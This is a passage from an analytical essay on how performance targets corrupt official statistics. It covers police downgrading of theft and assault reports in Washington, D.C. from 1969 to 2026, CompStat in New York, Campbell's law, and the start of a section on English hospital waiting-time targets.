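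The panel found these challenges "largely wanting". It did correct Lewis and Postol on one point, concluding that friction with the air could not have made the warheads glow as brightly as they did and that something was probably burning. It also criticised the Army for leaving the tapes out of its scoring. The panel called the study that the Army commissioned to justify this "cursory at best", and the study had used mostly edited news broadcasts instead of the original footage. The Army never gave the panel its scores for individual Scuds, so the physicists could compare the two totals but could not check which of the failures on tape the Army had counted as kills.

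## Washington's larceny figures and Campbell's law, 1969 to 1976

President Richard Nixon's administration was trying to reduce crime in Washington, D.C. Police officers there estimated the value of stolen property, and their estimates helped determine how many serious crimes the city appeared to have.

### The capital as a test

In his 1968 campaign, Nixon proposed making Washington a "national laboratory" for law enforcement. Local governments handled crime in most American cities, but the federal government controlled the capital directly, so the president could try out his programme there. In *Remarks With Participants in the Bipartisan Congressional Leadership Meeting on Crime*, Nixon (1969) told the leaders of Congress that Washington should be an example of a safe city to the nation and the world, and called the current situation disgraceful.

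Jerry Wilson, the city's new police chief, told the same meeting that reported crime had risen 22% in a year and, on its current trend, would climb from 55,000 offences annually to 80,000 by 1972. He admitted that the older figures in his comparison were doubtful, saying of 1958, the city's low year for crime, that "we were fudging on our statistics some then".

The police force grew from 2,958 officers in mid-1968 to 5,100 in September 1970, according to *Getting the Crime Rate Down* (Seidman and Couzens, 1974), the main study of the programme's statistics. The city also installed brighter street lights and expanded its treatment of drug addicts.

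The White House wanted quick results. In *The War on Crime in the District of Columbia 1955-1975*, a history he wrote after leaving the police, Wilson (1978) describes a meeting in January 1970 where officials told the deputy mayor that street crime had to fall by 1 May, and that the administration intended to replace the city government if it didn't. At about this time Wilson made the six inspectors who commanded the patrol districts answerable for reducing crime. By the summer two had moved to other posts and two had retired.

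### The $50 cutoff

The measure of success was the FBI's Crime Index, which added up seven kinds of crime: murder, rape, robbery, aggravated assault, burglary, car theft, and larceny (theft without force or fraud) of $50 or more. Every crime counted equally, so a murder added as much to the total as the theft of a $50 radio.

A theft of $49 did not count toward the index. The police set the value, usually without seeing the property, and the owner might have been exaggerating for an insurance claim. An officer could take a $60 theft out of the index by recording it as $49. This is downgrading, or recording an event in a less serious category than the facts support so that it leaves the published count. It required no change in the rules and was hard to tell from an honest mistake.

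Washington's crime index fell from 62,229 crimes in 1969 to 59,311 in 1970, and in the first half of 1971 it was 17% lower than a year earlier. That August Patrick Collins, a reporter at the *Washington Daily News*, found several thefts that the police had valued at about $49, although insurance companies had paid the victims hundreds of dollars more. Collins inferred that the police were deliberately undervaluing thefts. Suspicion about the city's crime figures led to new inquiries in 2025 and 2026.

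The police replied that nobody can value missing property precisely and that there had always been errors. This was a reasonable answer to a handful of bad valuations, and refuting it would require evidence that undervaluation had become more common.

### Thefts above and below the line

Seidman and Couzens thought tracing a year's victims and revaluing their property would be too large a task, so they used the monthly totals that the police sent to the FBI. The police also reported thefts under $50, which the index excluded, so a downgraded theft should disappear from the $50-and-over total and appear in the under-$50 total.

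They therefore watched the relationship between the two columns. Thieves are unlikely to change their habits much from one month to the next, apart from seasonal swings, so the share of thefts worth $50 or more should be fairly stable. Inflation should push it up slowly, as property once worth $48 comes to be worth $50. In other large American cities the share did generally rise. Washington followed the same pattern until 1969, and then its share fell sharply. Wilson's history gives the yearly numbers, from which the shares follow:

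| Year | Thefts of $50 or more | Thefts under $50 | Share at $50 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1968 | 7,876 | 14,293 | 36% |
| 1969 | 11,508 | 20,402 | 36% |
| 1970 | 9,414 | 23,224 | 29% |
| 1971 | 7,622 | 19,260 | 28% |
| 1972 | 6,217 | 15,169 | 29% |
| 1973 | 7,880 | 15,021 | 34% |
| 1974 | 11,271 | 13,733 | 45% |

In 1970 the police recorded about 2,100 fewer large thefts than the year before and about 2,800 more small ones.

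Seidman and Couzens used a method from the psychologist Donald Campbell to test whether the change had to do with police management. *Reforms as experiments* (Campbell, 1969) had argued for judging reforms by how a series of figures behaves before and after an abrupt change. The anti-crime programme was hard to test this way because it was introduced gradually. Wilson's promotion to chief in August 1969 had a definite date, and he had reportedly threatened to replace commanders who could not reduce crime. Seidman and Couzens therefore compared the relationship between the two kinds of theft before and after his promotion.

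They fitted a straight line to the monthly figures, adjusted for the seasons:

- thefts under $50 = A + B × thefts of $50 or more + error

B is the slope, the number of extra small thefts that went with each extra large one. From July 1967 to August 1969 it was 1.242, and the number of large thefts accounted for 81% of the variation in small ones. From September 1969 to June 1971 the slope was 0.306, and the number of large thefts accounted for less than 9% of the variation. The second slope was not statistically distinguishable from zero, so the number of large thefts in a month had become almost useless for predicting the number of small ones.

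In the first half of 1971 the police recorded about 634 large thefts a month. For that number, the line for the earlier period predicts about 1,210 small thefts a month, and the line for the later period predicts about 1,780.

A Chow test checks whether such a change could be due to chance by comparing how well one line fits all 48 months with how well two separate lines fit the two periods. The more the two lines improve the fit, the larger the test's result, F. A value of about 5 would have been significant at the 1% level, and Seidman and Couzens got 86.4.

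They admitted that these results were "not entirely satisfactory". The test assumes that each month's error is random, but a standard check, the Durbin-Watson statistic, showed that one month's error helped to predict the next. The statistic should be close to 2, but it was 1.18 for the first period and 0.74 for the second. Such errors can make a result look more certain than it is, and may mean that the equation leaves out something important. However, the shift was also plain on a graph, and the two series had moved roughly in parallel since 1962.

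Seidman and Couzens also could not rule out that Nixon's programme had worked better against large thefts than small ones. They found this hard to believe, because often nobody knew the size of a theft until an officer valued it.

### The complaint books

The police offered a better explanation after a newspaper published an early version of the study. Station houses had kept "complaint books" for dog bites, property damage and other minor matters, and officers had often entered petty thefts there, especially those of $5 or less. These thefts never reached the central records. Wilson ordered stations to stop using the books in late 1969, so small thefts would have seemed to increase as stations began to report them.

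Seidman and Couzens checked this by removing every theft under $5. If the complaint books explained the pattern, the number of thefts between $5 and $50 should have kept its old relationship with the number of large ones, but it didn't. Removing the thefts under $5 barely changed the series of small thefts, and the two versions had a correlation of 0.989. The break may have come somewhat later in the new series, which Seidman and Couzens thought natural because a new chief's influence takes time to spread.

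This check is weaker than it looks. In a history published four years after the study, Wilson writes that some stations had also used the books for thefts from parked cars and thefts of car accessories, and that investigators found burglaries in them in 1966. Many of those thefts must have involved more than $5, so excluding the lowest-value thefts would not have excluded all the newly reported ones. Wilson also dates the order against the books to September 1969, the first month of Seidman and Couzens's second period, so the order's effect is hard to separate from the new chief's.

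The books alone cannot show why recorded thefts of $50 or more fell. If theft of all kinds was declining while stations reported more of the small cases, the figures could show much the same pattern without any downgrading.

### Burglary, robbery and other cities

An officer can downgrade a burglary to a larceny by ignoring the break-in, and then undervalue what the burglar took. Robbery is harder to downgrade because the victim was there and may object, but Seidman and Couzens cite a *Baltimore Sun* report of an officer doing it. A 61-year-old man said a robber had punched him repeatedly as he got out of a taxi. The man was wearing a bloodstained bandage when the officer interviewed him, but the officer recorded a simple larceny without injury.

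The monthly figures had no separate column where downgraded burglaries or robberies would show up, so Seidman and Couzens reversed the test and used large thefts as an example of a falsified series. They reasoned that if burglaries continued to rise and fall with large thefts after August 1969, the police were probably downgrading burglaries too.

The slope linking burglary to large thefts fell only from 1.234 to 0.957, with an F of about 10. Seidman and Couzens concluded that the police were downgrading burglaries more often, though they acknowledged that the evidence was weaker than for larceny. It is weak, because the two crimes would also move together if both were really becoming less common. For robbery the relationship changed much more, with an F of about 23, but Seidman and Couzens drew no conclusion about whether the police were downgrading robberies.

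Seidman and Couzens looked more casually at 29 other cities. In Baltimore, large and small thefts moved in opposite directions during the last four months of the data, while patrolmen were telling the *Sun* about pressure to downgrade. Similar patterns appeared at some point in Atlanta, Chicago, Cleveland, Oakland and Seattle. Police in cities without the pattern may still have undervalued thefts, since the method cannot detect a force that has always done so at the same rate.

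### The audit

In October 1971, after a meeting with Nixon, Wilson announced an outside audit. The accounting firm Ernst & Ernst examined three years of records starting from July 1969. Those records covered almost nothing from before Wilson's promotion, so the audit could not show whether he had made a difference.

The auditors took 440 thefts that the police had valued at between $35 and $65 and tried to establish what the property was really worth. They found 74 errors. In 64 cases the police had made the theft look less serious than it was, and in 9 they had made it look more serious. Mere imprecision should have produced a more even split, so this result is stronger evidence of downgrading than the Chow test. However, the auditors relied partly on what victims told them, and victims may exaggerate.

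In the last of the three years, the police valued 96 of the 149 sampled thefts below $50. The auditors reclassified 35 of those as $50 or more and 3 others as below $50. They found more errors that year than in the previous two, but police reports had begun to include the victim's valuation, which made errors easier to find.

Wilson drew a different conclusion from the same audit. He wrote that the overall error rate had gone down, and that correcting the errors would make the fall in index crimes over the period 38% rather than 34%. The two conclusions are compatible, because larceny was only part of the index, and errors already common in the first year would have lowered that year's count too.

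In January 1973 the FBI began to include all larcenies in the index, because inflation had made the $50 cutoff less meaningful. Officers no longer gained anything by valuing a theft just below $50. The police still recorded the two categories separately, and between 1972 and 1974 thefts of $50 or more rose by 81% while smaller ones fell by 9%. Rapid inflation must account for some of this, but such a large reversal just after the incentive disappeared fits the suspicion that officers had been undervaluing thefts.

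### How much of the fall was real

Seidman and Couzens concluded that downgrading accounted for "at least part of the decline" and that nobody could say precisely how much. Wilson's yearly figures allow a rough estimate. If large thefts had remained 36% of all thefts in 1970, the police would have recorded about 2,350 more of them, and the index would have fallen by 1% that year instead of 5%. This estimate probably overstates the effect of downgrading, because some of the small thefts were cases that the police would once have left in the complaint books.

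The $50 line matters much less over a longer period. The index for the same seven crimes fell by 40% between 1969 and 1972, or by 37% with the same correction for larceny. Car thefts, which counted in the index whatever the car's value, fell by 48%. Downgraded burglaries could account for some more of the decline, but nothing in the larceny figures suggests that most of it was false.

According to the Metropolitan Police Department's official biography, *Jerry V. Wilson*, Wilson achieved a 34% reduction in crime from a peak of 82,000 offences. That peak matches a total in Wilson's history that includes thefts under $50, so moving thefts from one side of the $50 line to the other could not have affected it. Failing to record crimes could have. The *Washington Post* reported in 1972 that the police filed no written report on almost 40% of calls about major crimes, but nobody could use that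 figure to correct the trend without knowing whether the share had changed.

Data on the same crimes, collected over the same years by someone with no stake in the figures, would have helped show whether crime had fallen. The Census Bureau interviewed residents of 13 large cities about crimes they had suffered in about 1973, and Washington had the lowest rates of assault and household burglary. Wilson took this as support for his figures. The survey suggests that the city was safer than its reputation, but it can't show that crime had fallen because there was no comparable survey from 1969.

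Wilson also made some decisions that raised the count. In 1971 the department found that it had been leaving out hundreds of reported rapes a year, mostly by men the victims knew, and began to include them. Wilson removed one district inspector for practices likely to leave crimes unrecorded, such as holding back larceny reports until a detective had reviewed them. He accepted that pressure to reduce crime "will certainly lead to some efforts to downgrade crime reports". He thought the pressure worthwhile because it made the police believe that preventing crime was their job, and he relied on inspections to limit the downgrading.

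### Campbell's law

Campbell had warned in 1969 that officials would change how they kept records once the public began to judge them by the results. Seidman and Couzens quoted the warning, and Campbell in turn used their study as evidence for a more general claim. *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (Campbell, 1976) proposed two "pessimistic laws", at least for the United States. The more people use a quantitative indicator to make decisions, Campbell wrote, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures" and the more likely it will be to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to ...". These two statements together are now known as Campbell's law. The paper appeared again in a journal as Campbell (1979).

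Campbell's law says that using a number to make decisions tends to corrupt the number, as happened with Washington's larceny figures, and to distort the work it is supposed to measure. One of Campbell's examples of the second effect is the share of crimes that the police solve. Burglars who confessed to many earlier burglaries improved that figure and could get lighter sentences in return, so some apparently confessed to crimes they had not committed. Another example is the body count in Vietnam, which the military adopted as a more cautious and verifiable measure than its earlier estimates of enemy casualties. Commanders then came under pressure to produce bodies, which Campbell saw as a cause of the My Lai massacre.

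Campbell conceded that his evidence was mostly anecdotal. Seidman and Couzens had given him more systematic evidence, but he overstated it. He wrote that the main effect of Nixon's crackdown had been to corrupt the crime figures, citing an early version of their paper and two magazine articles. Seidman and Couzens had claimed only that corruption explained part of the decline, and the fall in car thefts makes Campbell's version hard to accept.

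The pressure can also push a number up. In 1958 the Washington police began assigning officers to precincts by workload, using a formula that gave heavy weight to reported crimes. A commander who left crimes unrecorded therefore lost officers. Serious offences and thefts reported across the city rose by 2,666 the next year, and Wilson attributes most of the increase to five precincts that had started reporting more fully. The incentive probably made the figures more accurate.

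Campbell's law differs from Goodhart's law, though people often treat them as the same. Charles Goodhart, a British economist writing about monetary policy in 1975, argued that a statistical regularity tends to break down once officials use it for control. If a central bank restricts one kind of money because prices have tended to follow it, banks and their customers may switch to another kind, and the old relationship disappears without anyone misreporting anything. Campbell was concerned with how people change a number, and their own work, when their jobs or budgets depend on that number. In Washington, Goodhart's law would predict that the index would become a worse guide to crime once the White House managed the city by it. Campbell's law helps explain why, since the officers who filled in the reports worked for commanders who could lose their posts if the index didn't fall.

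## CompStat and the downgrading of crimes, 1994 to 2026

In April 1994 the New York City Police Department began holding regular meetings to question precinct commanders about their crime figures. The meetings grew into CompStat, a system that many other police forces copied. William Bratton, who had become commissioner that January, built it on four principles, which *The Metropolitan Police Department's Crime Data Reporting Processes and Data Reliability Controls* (D.C. Office of the Inspector General, 2026) lists as accurate and timely intelligence, rapid deployment, effective tactics, and follow-up that holds commanders accountable. CompStat is a system for managing people, and its reference standard is an officer's decision about what crime took place.

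### The meeting

Every week the department totalled seven kinds of crime for each precinct: murder, rape, robbery, felony assault, burglary, grand larceny and car theft. It compared each total with the same period a year earlier. Commanders came to headquarters in groups, and each could expect a turn at the lectern about once a month. Senior chiefs put maps of recent crimes on a screen and asked what the commander knew about, for example, a run of burglaries, and what the precinct was doing about it. A commander who answered poorly could lose command of the precinct.

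CompStat had merits. Before 1994, headquarters often received crime figures months late and seldom asked precinct commanders about them. Under CompStat, a cluster of robberies could attract attention within days.

CompStat's weakness was that commanders supervised the people who produced their crime figures. A patrol officer wrote the report, a supervisor in the same precinct approved the category, and both worked for the commander who had to explain the total. Comparing each year's count with the previous year's made the problem worse. If actual crime was flat, a commander who had kept 50 felonies out of one year's count had to keep out 50 again the next year to report no change, and more than 50 to report a fall.

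### How a theft becomes a smaller theft

In New York a theft usually counts as grand larceny only if the property is worth more than $1,000. Suppose someone has a laptop stolen from a café and tells the police it cost $1,100. An officer who accepts that figure records a felony, which adds one to the precinct's total. If a supervisor finds the same model second-hand for $900 and the officer uses that price, the theft becomes petit larceny, a misdemeanour outside the seven categories. Retired commanders told the researchers John Eterno and Eli Silverman that colleagues had searched eBay for prices in this way.

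The lower price may be the right one, because New York law values stolen property at its market value when that can be established. Looking up prices becomes downgrading when supervisors do it for thefts just above the line but not for those just below it. This can be detected only by looking across many reports, as in the 1974 study of Washington's $50 cutoff.

Other crimes are downgraded in different ways. An officer who doubts a robbery victim can record the crime as lost property. An officer can also decline to write a report, which leaves an auditor nothing to reclassify.

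### What retired officers remembered

Eterno had been a captain in the department, and Silverman had written an admiring book about CompStat in the 1990s. In 2008 they sent a questionnaire to 1,197 retired officers ranked captain or above, and 491 replied. They asked respondents to rate, from 1 to 10, how much pressure they had felt to reduce serious crime and how strongly the department had demanded honest statistics. Officers who had served under CompStat reported more pressure to reduce crime and weaker demands for honest statistics than those who had retired before it. More than 100 said the pressure had led some supervisors and commanders to manipulate the numbers.

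In 2012 Eterno, Silverman and Arvind Verma emailed a survey to 4,069 retired officers of all ranks, and 1,962 responded. Roughly half of those who had retired since 2002 said they personally knew of a manipulated crime report, and most of these said they knew of several.

These answers are hard to reconcile with the department's view that only a few bad commanders downgraded crimes, but they don't show the rate of downgrading. An officer who knows of three altered reports may have seen them over 20 years, and two officers may be describing the same report. The city recorded several hundred thousand complaints a year. People with a grievance may also have been more likely to reply. The comparison between older and newer retirees is better evidence because both groups presumably included people with grievances, although the older group was recalling events from much longer ago.

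### The 81st Precinct

Adrian Schoolcraft, an officer in the 81st Precinct in Brooklyn, secretly recorded roll calls and conversations at his station in 2008 and 2009. On the recordings, supervisors demand more summonses and street stops. They also discourage officers from taking a robbery complaint if the victim won't come in to talk to detectives. That rule might deter some false claims, but it would also leave real robberies unrecorded when the victim doesn't have time to visit the station.

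Schoolcraft took his concerns to the department's auditors. In October 2009 police supervisors came to his apartment and had him taken to a hospital, which held him in a psychiatric ward for six days. The *Village Voice* published the recordings in 2010. The department's investigators concluded that year that the precinct had made a concerted effort to underreport crime, but the public learned of this only in 2012, when the newspaper obtained their report. The city later settled Schoolcraft's lawsuit for $600,000.

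The recordings are better evidence of what supervisors told officers than a survey would be, because they do not depend on anyone's memory. However, they cover only one of 76 precincts, and Schoolcraft did not choose it at random.

### A small error rate

In 2011 Police Commissioner Raymond Kelly asked three former federal prosecutors to examine how the department audited its crime figures. One of them died during the work, and the other two, David Kelley and Sharon McCarthy, completed the report of the Crime Reporting Review Committee in April 2013.

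The department's auditors regularly reread samples of reports to check whether the category matched the facts described. By their count, the share of misclassified reports fell from more than 4% in 2000 to about 1.5% at the end of the decade. The committee thought the auditing was a serious effort, but found that the errors tended to make crimes look less serious, in patterns that gave some support to the stories of deliberate downgrading. It also found that the errors could appreciably affect the published rates for some crimes.

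A hypothetical example shows how 1.5% can matter. Suppose a city records 80,000 petty thefts and 40,000 grand larcenies, but 1.5% of the petty thefts should have been recorded as grand larcenies. Those 1,200 cases equal 3% of the grand larceny total. If the city reported a 2% fall in grand larceny, and the previous year's figures had no such errors, grand larceny actually rose by about 1%.

The audits were also better at finding misclassified crimes than unrecorded ones. An officer who turned away a robbery victim left no report for the auditors to sample. The department had begun comparing emergency calls with crime reports, which can reveal such cases, and the committee wanted it to do more of this.

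### Death certificates and insurance claims

In *The City That Became Safe* (2011), Franklin Zimring, a criminologist at the University of California, Berkeley, compared police figures with data on the same events collected by people outside the department who had no stake in the results. Police figures showed the homicide rate falling by 82% between 1990 and 2009, and health officials, who count homicides from death certificates, recorded almost exactly the same decline. Car theft recorded by police fell by 94%, and insurance claims for stolen cars fell about as steeply.

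Zimring's comparison of police counts with death certificates and car insurance claims rules out the idea that New York's long fall in crime was a statistical trick. It is less useful for judging Eterno and Silverman's accusations, because it covers the crimes that are hardest to downgrade. A commander can do little to hide a body, and most owners of stolen cars need a police report for their insurer. Felony assault and grand larceny leave more to an officer's judgment, and no insurer or coroner keeps a complete count of either. Eterno and Silverman pointed to city health data showing that hospital treatment for assaults increased over several years when the police recorded fewer assaults. More people going to hospital with minor injuries could explain some of that increase, but the hospital figures do concern one of the crimes in dispute.

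Peter Moskos, a sociologist who had been a police officer in Baltimore, made a different argument. Police have always fudged some reports, he reasoned, and if they fudge about as many each year, the trend is still right even though every annual total is wrong. The arithmetic supports him, provided that the same share of crimes goes missing each year:

- recorded crimes = true crimes × (1 − share hidden)

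If the true number of crimes falls from 1,000 to 800 and the police hide 10% each year, they record 900 and then 720, which is also a fall of 20%. If the share they hide rises from 10% to 15%, they record 900 and then 680, a fall of 24%. If crime stayed at 1,000, the police would have to raise the hidden share from 10% to 28% to record a 20% fall, and they would have to keep raising it to record further falls. Recorded robbery in New York fell by 84% between 1990 and 2009. To produce that fall solely by hiding robberies, commanders would have had to end up hiding more than five in every six.

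Moskos's argument therefore works well against the claim that downgrading explains most of a large decline, but less well for a change of two or three points from one year to the next, which is what a commander had to explain at the lectern. It also assumes that the hidden share stayed roughly constant, while the surveys suggest that pressure to hide crimes grew under CompStat. The 2013 committee's error rates suggest the opposite, at least for misclassified reports. Both could be true if officers increasingly left crimes unrecorded instead of misclassifying them, but nobody measured that over the whole period.

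### Washington's daily count

The police in Washington, D.C. began adopting parts of CompStat in 2002. They publish a daily count of nine kinds of crime, including homicide, robbery, burglary, theft and assault with a dangerous weapon. The count lists each incident only under its most serious offence, and it leaves out less serious offences and some fairly serious ones.

In May 2025 the police department in Washington, D.C., suspended Michael Pulliam, a district commander, on suspicion of improperly changing crime data, which he denied. On 11 August President Donald Trump declared a crime emergency, took temporary control of the police and sent in the National Guard. He accused the city of producing "phony crime stats". The published figures showed that violent crime fell 35% from 2023 to 2024.

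Republicans on the House Oversight Committee interviewed Pulliam's seven serving counterparts and one suspended commander. *Leadership Breakdown* (2025), by the committee's majority staff, says that under Pamela Smith, who became police chief in 2023, commanders had to account for crime in their districts at five briefings a week, two in person and three by video. Earlier chiefs had held one a week. Commander E (the staff withheld the names) recalled having to explain 13 robberies that had happened in about a day, and feeling like the person who had committed them. Several commanders said Smith removed people who brought bad news. One said Smith got more upset about the nine published types of crime than about other crimes.

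Commander A gave the most direct account of a downgrading. After a shooting in which nobody was hit, the commander reported an assault with a dangerous weapon to the patrol chief, who called an executive assistant chief. The patrol chief then called back and said it sounded like endangerment with a firearm. Commander A asked whether that was a question or an order. The patrol chief replied that the executive assistant chief had said it was endangerment, and that became the classification. The city had only recently created this offence, for reckless gunfire, and it is not among the nine published crimes.

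This is one commander's account of one shooting, and it omits facts that would show which offence was correct, such as whether the gunman was firing at someone. Commander A said Smith required these conversations before officers chose a category. The first category entered was therefore already the lower one, and an auditor who searched the records for changed classifications would find nothing.

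Commander B described a simpler case. Someone comes home to find the door open and the television gone, and the report lists an unlawful entry and a theft. Both offences took place, but together they are a burglary. Recording them separately lowers the burglary count, and unlawful entry is not a published crime. The theft may still appear in the published figures, in which case the total stays the same but burglary, the more alarming category, shrinks.

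### Two readings of the same interviews

Five days later, the House Oversight Committee's Democratic staff published their own account of the same interviews, *Exposing the False Claims Justifying the Trump Administration's Attacks* (2025). It reports that all eight commanders thought crime had fallen since 2023, including Commander A, the Republicans' main witness, who said "I've lived that." Commander D had felt no pressure to choose less serious categories, and Commander F answered "no" when asked about indirect pressure to use the new offences.

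Several commanders also gave legal reasons why the new offences may not have reduced the published count. Commander D thought most endangerment cases would previously have been classified as unlawful discharge of a weapon, a lesser crime. If so, the new charge moved those cases up a category and took none of them out of the assault figures. Commanders also pointed out that classifications change for ordinary reasons, such as when a witness withdraws a story or a video contradicts it.

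Commander B, who had described the disappearing burglaries, gave the Democrats a good argument against hiding crime, saying that if a commander hides it, the chief will move officers to another district. Washington's precincts had faced the same incentive in 1958, when a workload formula rewarded those that reported more crime. In 2025 commanders had that reason to report crime fully, but the briefings gave them a reason not to, and commanders may have weighed the two differently.

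The Democratic staff overstated the testimony when they wrote that the commanders "consistently" denied feeling pressure to downgrade, because Commander A had told the committee that there was "always pressure" towards unreported offences. The Republicans quoted far less of the testimony that favoured the police. They had not released the full transcripts when the Democrats published, so nobody outside the committee could check either side's selection of quotes.

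### Six thousand reports

The US Attorney's office in Washington, led by Jeanine Pirro, a Trump appointee, did its own investigation. A December 2025 draft blamed misclassification mainly on a "culture of coercive fear" under Smith, according to FOX 5 DC's *MPD crime data reportedly skewed amid 'culture of coercive fear'*. It also quoted witnesses who said officers had downgraded crimes for years before she became chief.

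Pirro then announced that her staff had reviewed almost 6,000 reports and interviewed more than 50 witnesses. The Washington Examiner's *Pirro says MPD statistics were manipulated but decides against pursuing charges* reported that a "significant number" of the reports had been misclassified, making crime look lower than it was. Fox News quoted her as saying the conduct did not amount to a crime.

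The review gives no error rate because it does not include the number of misclassified reports or explain how prosecutors chose the 6,000. Citing the leaked draft, the Democratic staff wrote that it had found six cases wrongly recorded as endangerment with a firearm, none of which should have been an assault with a dangerous weapon. That counts against Commander A's suspicion of a wider pattern. But the draft also found ten aggravated assaults that should have been assaults with a dangerous weapon. The Democrats presented this as a contradiction of the Republican findings, although aggravated assault, like endangerment with a firearm, is not one of the nine published crimes, so these ten errors lowered the published count. Ten is small compared with the 1,029 assaults with a dangerous weapon that the city recorded in 2024. Most of the errors Pirro had in mind may have involved other crimes,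 such as theft.

### The internal investigation

In the spring of 2026, the department's internal affairs investigators finished a 554-page report that linked 19 officers to misconduct over crime data, according to The Washington Times (2026). Captain George Donigian admitted improperly recording crimes as less serious and blamed "extreme pressure and maltreatment" at the briefings. Investigators found that he had downgraded 360 thefts to "taking property without right", an offence outside the daily count. They also found that Pulliam had reclassified 157 offences, which he said he did to make the records more accurate.

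The 360 thefts are the firmest figure in the Washington case because they are backed by a confession, which is better evidence than an unexplained change of category. Even if Donigian had downgraded all of them in 2024, they would equal only about 3% of the 13,015 thefts the city recorded that year, not counting thefts from cars. Investigators found problems in other districts too. A lieutenant told them that everyone knew the 7th District was "cooking the books" and that this explained its fall in crime, but an officer's belief about the cause of a trend is weaker evidence than a count of altered reports.

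The practice began before Smith became chief. In March 2019 a captain emailed officers asking them to reclassify minor thefts as taking property without right, according to court records quoted by the Washington Free Beacon. A police official acknowledged that the captain did so because the daily report did not track the lesser offence. Charlotte Djossou, a sergeant who had complained about the practice, sued the department in 2020 and settled in August 2025.

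In May 2026 the department served termination letters on 13 officials, as Axios reported in *D.C. police in turmoil after allegations of crime stats being cooked* (2026). The letters proposed dismissal, and the disciplinary proceedings were still under way at the end of July, according to NOTUS's *Inspection Finds 'Systemic Breakdown' in D.C Police's Crime Reporting*. Internal affairs did not find that Smith had ordered anyone to misclassify a crime. Smith, who had resigned in December, denied manipulating the figures and did not speak to the investigators. If the investigators were right about her, fear of the briefings was enough to make officials misclassify crimes without an order.

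### A review unit that closed in 2013

Mayor Muriel Bowser asked the city's inspector general for a separate inquiry. His report of 28 July 2026 found a "prolonged, systemic breakdown" of the department's controls over crime data between 2015 and 2025.

Until about 2013, the department's Staff Review Unit checked whether the category on a report matched the officer's description of events. Its reviewers worked outside the patrol districts, so they did not answer to the commanders whose figures they were checking. They could send a report back, and the unit's coordinator made the final decision in a dispute. The department closed the unit while changing computer systems and did not replace it, though the department's written rules continued to assign work to the unit for more than a decade.

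The later computer system, Mark43, let authorised users change the category of an approved report without a second approval and without notifying the officer who wrote it. Staff needed this ability to correct data for the FBI. The system logged every edit, but nobody was assigned to read the logs. In August 2025 a police supervisor told a dispatcher to record three calls under one case number, believing they concerned a single event. The calls turned out to concern three burglaries, and the records were corrected because the dispatcher had asked about it.

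AP's *Washington crime stats system experienced a systemic breakdown of internal controls* (2026) noted that the inspector general's report did not indicate fraud or intent. This does not clear the police department, because the inspectors left the question of whether particular records were true to the other investigations. They did examine 107 reports that supervisors had sent back to officers, and found missing or inadequate information in 66 of them. This checked only whether the reports were complete, and a complete report can still record a burglary as an unlawful entry. Some of the people they interviewed said that supervisors had influenced classifications to fit the crime trends they wanted.

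The inspector general recommended a new independent review unit that would, among other things, compare emergency calls with the resulting crime reports. The department agreed to create the unit but declined to have it review the calls. It argued that operators don't know the criminal code and that an officer at the scene will often reach a different conclusion. The inspector general replied that a difference isn't necessarily an error, and that the comparison could reveal crimes missing from the records altogether. The inspector general's argument is stronger, because a unit that reads only crime reports cannot find crimes that officers never wrote up.

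### 126 homicides or 116

For 2025, the Washington police counted 126 homicides, while the FBI's figures for the city showed 116. The inspector general concluded that each figure was correct under its own rules, although the gap looks suspicious during a scandal over crime statistics. The police use definitions from the city's criminal code and date a case by when someone reported it, while the FBI uses national definitions and the date the crime occurred. The FBI's figures also include cases from other agencies, such as the transit police.

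The inspector general did not say how much each difference contributed. Including other agencies can only raise the FBI's count, so the definitions and dates presumably account for the gap. The department's published number was the higher of the two, which is reassuring, because a department that wanted the city to look safer would publish a lower one. The police total also changes slightly as cases develop, and had been 127 on 1 January 2026.

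Homicide is also the crime for which Washington has the best outside data. In *Assessing Claims About the Reliability of D.C. Crime Data* (2025), the crime analyst Jeff Asher found that the police figures closely followed trends in the independent Gun Violence Archive and in the health department's data on firearm injuries. He called the murder statistics "very reliable". But he thought the police department's public website was probably overstating the fall in overall crime, although its reports to the FBI did not seem to. He also noticed that recorded robberies had fallen fairly evenly across the districts, which made it unlikely that one commander was responsible for the drop.

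### When officers expected someone to check

In early 2026 the Metropolitan Police Department gave officers compulsory training in classifying crimes, and in April it restricted who could edit reports. Its *2026 Year-to-Date Crime Comparison* (2026) shows how the number of recorded crimes changed.

| 1 January to 16 October | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homicide | 112 | 81 | −28% |
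| Robbery | 1,096 | 1,060 | −3% |
| Assault with a dangerous weapon | 733 | 1,037 | +41% |
| All violent crime | 2,022 | 2,255 | +12% |
| Burglary | 581 | 635 | +9% |

Weapon assaults account for the whole increase in violent crime. The total for all other violent crimes fell from 1,289 to 1,218. The police recorded 6.5 weapon assaults for every homicide in 2025 and 12.8 in 2026. It would be odd for armed attacks to become so much more common while killings became so much rarer, unless the attacks had become less deadly or the police had begun to count more of them.

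In the first half of 2026, aggravated assault rose by 45% in Washington but fell by an average of 2% across 21 cities, according to the Council on Criminal Justice's *Crime in Washington, DC* (2026), so a national cause is unlikely. The pattern resembles the rise in large thefts in Washington after 1973, when the $50 threshold stopped mattering.

Better classification does not explain the whole increase. Assaults with guns rose by only 13%. If commanders had mainly been turning shootings into endangerment cases, gun assaults should have risen sharply once they stopped. Most of the increase must have come from attacks with other weapons. Police told Axios (2026) that a significant percentage of domestic violence cases count as assaults with a dangerous weapon, so more violence at home, or more reports of it, could have contributed. Axios concluded that it was unclear how much of the increase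 was real.

The department could find out how much of the increase is real by having its new reviewers classify a random sample of 2025 assault reports by the standards of 2026, with the original categories hidden. If they upgraded few of the lesser assaults to assault with a dangerous weapon, most of the increase would be real.

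## Hospital targets and the recoding of patients, 2000 to 2026

In 2001 Tony Blair's government began publishing star ratings for hospitals and ambulance services in England. Each rating condensed about 50 measures, including a few key targets, into a single score. Managers whose organisations scored badly faced public embarrassment and a greater risk of losing their jobs. Like CompStat, the system judged managers by records that their own staff kept. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, called it "targets and terror" and compared it with Soviet production targets.

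### The four-hour clock

Hospitals had to admit, transfer or discharge patients within four hours of arriving at an accident and emergency (A&E) department. In 2002, 23% of patients stayed longer than that. Between April and June 2004, only 5.3% did, although more people were using A&E.

Patients reported a smaller improvement than the official figures showed. In national surveys, the share who said they had spent less than four hours in A&E rose from 69% in 2002–03 to 77% in 2004–05, when the official figure was 96%. People misjudge how long they have waited, and those who waited longest may have been more likely to reply, but a 19-point gap is hard to explain that way. Patients and hospitals may also have started timing the wait at different moments.

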